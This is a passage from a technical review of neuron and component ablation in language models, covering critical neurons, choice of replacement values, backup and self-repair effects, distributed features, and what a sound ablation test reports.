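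|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.9 | 1.5 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

Qin and colleagues found an increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, though their abstract attributes it to a model with 72 billion parameters. The rise in that larger model was about 2,200-fold, which is still a collapse. Three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters scored zero on all seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming after the neurons were removed.

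The critical neurons were mostly in the down-projections of the first and last layers. Other parts of the feed-forward branch were less fragile. Removing the ten top-ranked neurons there raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 18 to 40, whereas removing ten random neurons from the up-projection left it almost unchanged.

In the three largest models, Qin and colleagues also compared their ranking with simpler ones. Removing up to 1,000 neurons ranked by activation size did moderate damage, while removing those ranked by gradient size did limited damage that soon levelled off. The gradient does not account for how much removing a neuron changes its activation, which matters a great deal if a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest.

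DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B collapsed only after losing the last of its three critical neurons. It gave "Paris" a probability of 74% as the capital of France after the first removal, 46% after the second, and 0.0005% after the third. Llama-3.2-1B also breaks down when it loses four particular neurons together, but removing any one of them raised perplexity by less than 0.6. A ranking by single removals would therefore have missed them, just as it misses neurons A and B in the earlier example.

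Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons are not simply unusually large, because the collapse is the same with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. That rules out rounding or overflow as the cause, but not size, since an activation of 2,600 is just as large in 64-bit arithmetic. Their ranking also uses absolute changes, which favours neurons with large activations. The critical neurons may well be the ones that write the massive activations, and checking whether they write to the channels where those activations appear would settle this.

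Importance is also concentrated among feed-forward neurons in general, though less extremely. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026) examines five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over layers, the top 1% of each layer's feed-forward channels account for 51% to 72% of the paper's importance score.

The number of neurons that must be removed to break a model also depends on how the search selects them. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), the image-and-text model LLaVA collapsed at step 5 when neurons were removed from its down-projections, while InstructBLIP collapsed only at around step 1,200. The paper attributes the difference to architecture, but the search may have removed hundreds of harmless neurons from InstructBLIP before it reached one that mattered. InstructBLIP's language core is a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, which breaks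 when a single weight is zeroed, and Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning left such "super weights" in place in other models.

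## When does an ablation test mislead?

Ranking neurons by ablation can mislead because some of the damage can come from the value that replaces a neuron's output, rather than from losing the neuron. Ablation can also miss an important neuron when other parts of the network make up for its loss.

### The replacement value

Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 4.9 and 5.1, with an average of 5. The network adds twice this activation to the score of the correct class, and a bias of −10 cancels almost all of it. The neuron therefore carries almost no information about the input. Setting the activation to zero still lowers the score by about 10, enough to flip the label of any input where the correct class leads by less than that. Setting it to its average changes the score by at most 0.2, and replacing it with its value on another input (resampling) by at most 0.4.

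*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a component's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zeroing the output removes both, while replacing it with its average removes only the deviation. LLaMA2's massive activations behaved like the neuron in the example, since zeroing them was disastrous but fixing them at their average was harmless.

Resampling replaces a neuron's activation with its value on a random input. That value really occurs, but it can be wrong for the input at hand. Suppose a network chooses between two equally common classes, A and B, and one neuron's activation is +1 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The logit for A exceeds the logit for B by ten times the activation, so the intact network is almost always right and certain. With resampling, it is confidently wrong half of the time, and the loss averages 5. If the activation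 is instead set to a constant 0, the classes are tied and the loss is 0.69, which is the loss from not knowing which of two equally likely classes is right. The other 4.3 of the resampling loss comes from false information.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use "deletion" for the loss of information and "spoofing" for the harm from false or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average, which they find by gradient descent starting from the component's average output. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement picks a constant at random, so its expected damage is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

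Li and Janson tested this on the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, using a task where the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They also tried a counterfactual replacement, which swaps a component's output for the one it produces when the same sentence has other names. This removes the relevant information and leaves most of the context intact.

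| Replacement | Damage from the optimal constant, as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with the counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from another input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing its output with zero did nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant, and replacing it with its average did three times as much. Most of the damage measured by zeroing and averaging therefore came from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads the rest of the network.

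The optimal constant and the average can both mislead because they depend on the inputs the experimenter uses to calculate them. Suppose a component signals that a text is in French. If all the test sentences are French, replacing the component's output with its average preserves the signal, so the component looks useless. An average over texts in many languages would remove the signal and show the damage.

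Sometimes the choice of replacement value makes little difference, because the components matter so much that any replacement identifies them. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar losses on school mathematics problems after removing the five most important attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. In a factual recall test on GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranks the same component first with zeros, averages and swapped values.

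The choice of replacement value matters far more when researchers replace everything except a few components, to test whether those few are sufficient. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zeros, averages and resampled values gave results within seven points of each other when they replaced the selected components. When they replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampled values. Zeroing looks best here because it also deletes the components that normally oppose the prediction.

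*Thinking Sparks!* replaced the heads' outputs with zeros partly because replacing them with averages often barely distinguished between groups of heads. That is a risky reason to choose zeros, because the larger contrast may be due to spoofing. The paper accordingly treats a large loss only as evidence that the model needs the heads' complete output.

### Neurons that back each other up

Suppose two neurons each add 1 to a score, and the network gives the right label if the score exceeds 0.5. Removing either neuron leaves a score of 1, so the label stays the same. Removing both leaves 0, which makes the label wrong. Single-unit ablation therefore gives both neurons an importance of zero. Their Shapley values, which average each neuron's effect over all orders of removal, are one half each, because only the second removal changes the label and each neuron is second in half of the orders.

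If the score had to exceed 1.5 instead, removing either neuron would flip the label. The Shapley values would again be one half each, so they divide the credit fairly but don't show whether the neurons are backups or need each other. Comparing single and joint removals does. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) names the possible relations after logic gates:

| Relation | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both |
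|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either neuron is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND: the network needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER: the contributions add up | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Another way to find backups is to start with both neurons removed and restore one at a time. With a threshold of 0.5, restoring either neuron repairs the label, which shows that both matter. With a threshold of 1.5, restoring only one doesn't repair the label. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out, removal misses components that work in parallel and restoration misses those that work in series, so finding all of them requires both tests.

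Dai and colleagues note that testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A layer of 300 neurons has 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million triples. Removing the components already known to matter, then testing each of the others again, requires fewer tests. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, where three heads are mainly responsible for copying a name to the output and eight others are known backups. In the intact model, a backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, only slightly better than chance. With the three main heads removed, it did so 94% of the time. This result is useful but isn't independent evidence, because researchers had originally found the backups by removing the main heads and looking for changes.

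Not every function has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the components that four models use to tell living from non-living things, then searched the remaining components for a second compact group that could do the same job. It found none with a meaningful effect, although the search could have missed a backup spread over many components.

### Self-repair in language models

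A backup can also change its output when researchers remove the main component. They measure this self-repair by comparing a component's direct and total effects on the logit of the predicted token. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the logit through the skip connections alone. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they remove the component and let the later layers recompute their outputs. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later layers have restored 0.3.

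In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one layer at a time from Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers, as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the layer's output at the final token with its outputs for 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect, which includes changes in later layers, was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose information they could have used.

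Removing an attention layer in the middle of the model often made a later attention layer contribute more to the predicted token. Some late feed-forward branches, which normally lower that token's logit, also lowered it less. Together these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. They occurred even though McGrath and colleagues had trained the model without dropout, which had been proposed as a reason models learn to keep backups.

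In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, and tested the models on ordinary text instead of factual statements. They looked mainly at the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components overcompensated, so the logit rose after the removal.

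Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation and happens even if no later component responds. If removing a head reduces the norm of the residual stream, the normalisation scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token leads a rival by 10 logits, the head supplies 0.5 of that lead, and removing it scales up the rest by 2%. The lead is then 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. It has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so rescaling alone has restored 38% of the head's effect.

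Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. In places they describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If later layers restore 60% of the direct effect, an offset of 30% is half of the repair. They also clip each token's value to between 0 and 100%, because extreme values would otherwise dominate the average. Two tokens with values of −50% and 50% average 0 before clipping and 25% after. Rushing and Nanda advise against treating the 30% as precise.

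The replacement value also affects the rescaling. Removing one head in Pythia-160M shortened the residual stream on every token examined when the head's output was replaced with zeros, on 99% of tokens when it was replaced with averages, and on 91% when it was replaced with resampled values.

### Are the repairing components already at work?

Rushing and Nanda found that some feed-forward neurons contribute to "self-repair" by no longer cancelling part of a component's effect once that component is removed. This is simpler than what the term suggests, which is that one component activates when another fails. If a component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the component also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

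Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether this explains self-repair more generally. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values for a statement to their values for its false or true counterpart. A component that starts working only after a failure would stay flat at first and then respond. Most of the 81 later neurons and directions they tested instead changed roughly linearly. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it.

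Ablating a neuron by setting its activation to zero can overshoot. Suppose the activation is 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. Setting it to 3, the halfway point, would remove the difference between them, and changing the 4 to 2 would reverse it. Zero is on the same side of 3 as the "false" value, but three times as far away. Zeroing the neuron therefore inserts an exaggerated signal for "false" rather than removing the signal for "true".

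Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair happens only because the repairing components were already opposing the signal. There is good evidence that such components exist, but it comes from one kind of question and from a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where seven of ten heads followed the rule. Rescaling by normalisation is a separate cause, although Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much individual later components changed their contributions, and making the stream 2% larger changes a contribution by only 2%. Rushing and Nanda measured the effect on the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's share.

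Whole layers also oppose each other in ordinary use. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When the researchers removed the contribution instead, the next layer added something similar to it, most clearly in early layers.

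Using the next layer's Jacobian, Patrawala and colleagues found that many of the strongest parts of a layer's contribution lay in directions where the next layer's response was close to −1 times the change, which nearly cancels the copy on the skip connection. In other directions the response was around +0.5 times the change, which enlarges it. However, GPT-2 shows self-repair without this opposition between neighbouring layers, so the opposition can't be the only cause of self-repair.

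Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. Accuracy often dropped right after the change and recovered in later layers, but in one model, TabPFN(2.5), it typically didn't recover from changes to early layers.

An experimenter can separate a component's own effect from the response of later components by holding their outputs at their clean values. *HydraHead* (2026) does this with all later attention outputs, and Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed too. But this direct effect can understate a component's importance. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had almost no direct effect, although removing them did great damage, because they act through later layers. The total effect is the right measure for predicting the harm from a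 hardware fault, since later layers will also compensate in the real network, but explaining how the intact network works requires both the direct and total effects.

### Features spread over many neurons

Single-neuron ablation also fails when the network spreads information across many neurons. Suppose a feature adds 0.1 to each of 100 neurons, and the next layer multiplies each activation by 0.1 and sums the results. The total is 1, and the prediction is correct as long as the total stays above 0.5. Removing any one neuron lowers the total only to 0.99, so the prediction doesn't change even though the feature is essential to it. The prediction fails only once 50 neurons are removed.

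Removing any one of these neurons does a little damage, so they aren't backups in the earlier sense. The damage won't show up in accuracy, though it may in the logits. The same 100 neurons can also carry up to 100 such features in perpendicular directions, so removing half of the neurons would damage many features at once and reveal little about any particular one.

The remedy is to remove the feature's direction. If h is the vector of activations and v a vector of length 1 along the feature, the ablated activations are

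h − (h·v)v

In the example, v has 0.1 in every position and the feature contributes exactly v, so this ablation removes the feature completely while changing each neuron by only 0.1. The total change has length 1, ten times the length of the change from removing the feature's share from one neuron. A fair comparison should therefore include a random change of the same length as a control, in addition to the rotated directions from the previous section.

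The experimenter must first find v, either by taking the difference between average activations with and without the feature or by using a sparse autoencoder. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) used an autoencoder to select 64 features in a model that predicts patients' deaths. Removing the 26 highest-ranked features changed the predicted probability by 0.170, while removing 26 chosen at random from the 64 changed it by 0.099. The random removal is a demanding control because all 64 features had already been selected for importance. But autoencoders reproduce activations imperfectly, so such a test also needs a run in which the activations pass through the autoencoder with no features removed.

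### What a sound test reports

- The replacement value, and the inputs behind it if it is an average or comes from other inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model and repeats its main experiments with averages. A ranking that changes with the replacement needs an explanation.
- The number of draws and their spread, for replacement values as well as for randomly chosen neurons. McGrath and colleagues found large differences between their 15 replacement prompts and warn that resampling needs a reasonably large sample.
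- A random control with the same number of components, from the same layers and with activations of similar size. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing five random heads lowered the mathematics score by 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8%, so the 40.6% loss from the selected heads clearly stands out. But in one model tested by *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), matched random groups of heads had effects of 20.3% and 23.9%. An effect of 20% from a selected group would mean nothing there.
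- The damage for each class or task. The same five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the general-knowledge score by only 0.2%, and a unit in AlexNet can be vital for waterfalls without noticeably affecting overall accuracy.
- Joint as well as single removals. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* removed the five heads most involved in continuing repeated text, the rest of a larger group they belonged to, and the whole group. The five heads alone had an effect of only 4.7% in GPT-2-medium and 3.6% in GPT-2-large. In four other models they mattered on their own, and the effects of the two parts added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group, as in the AND row of the table above.
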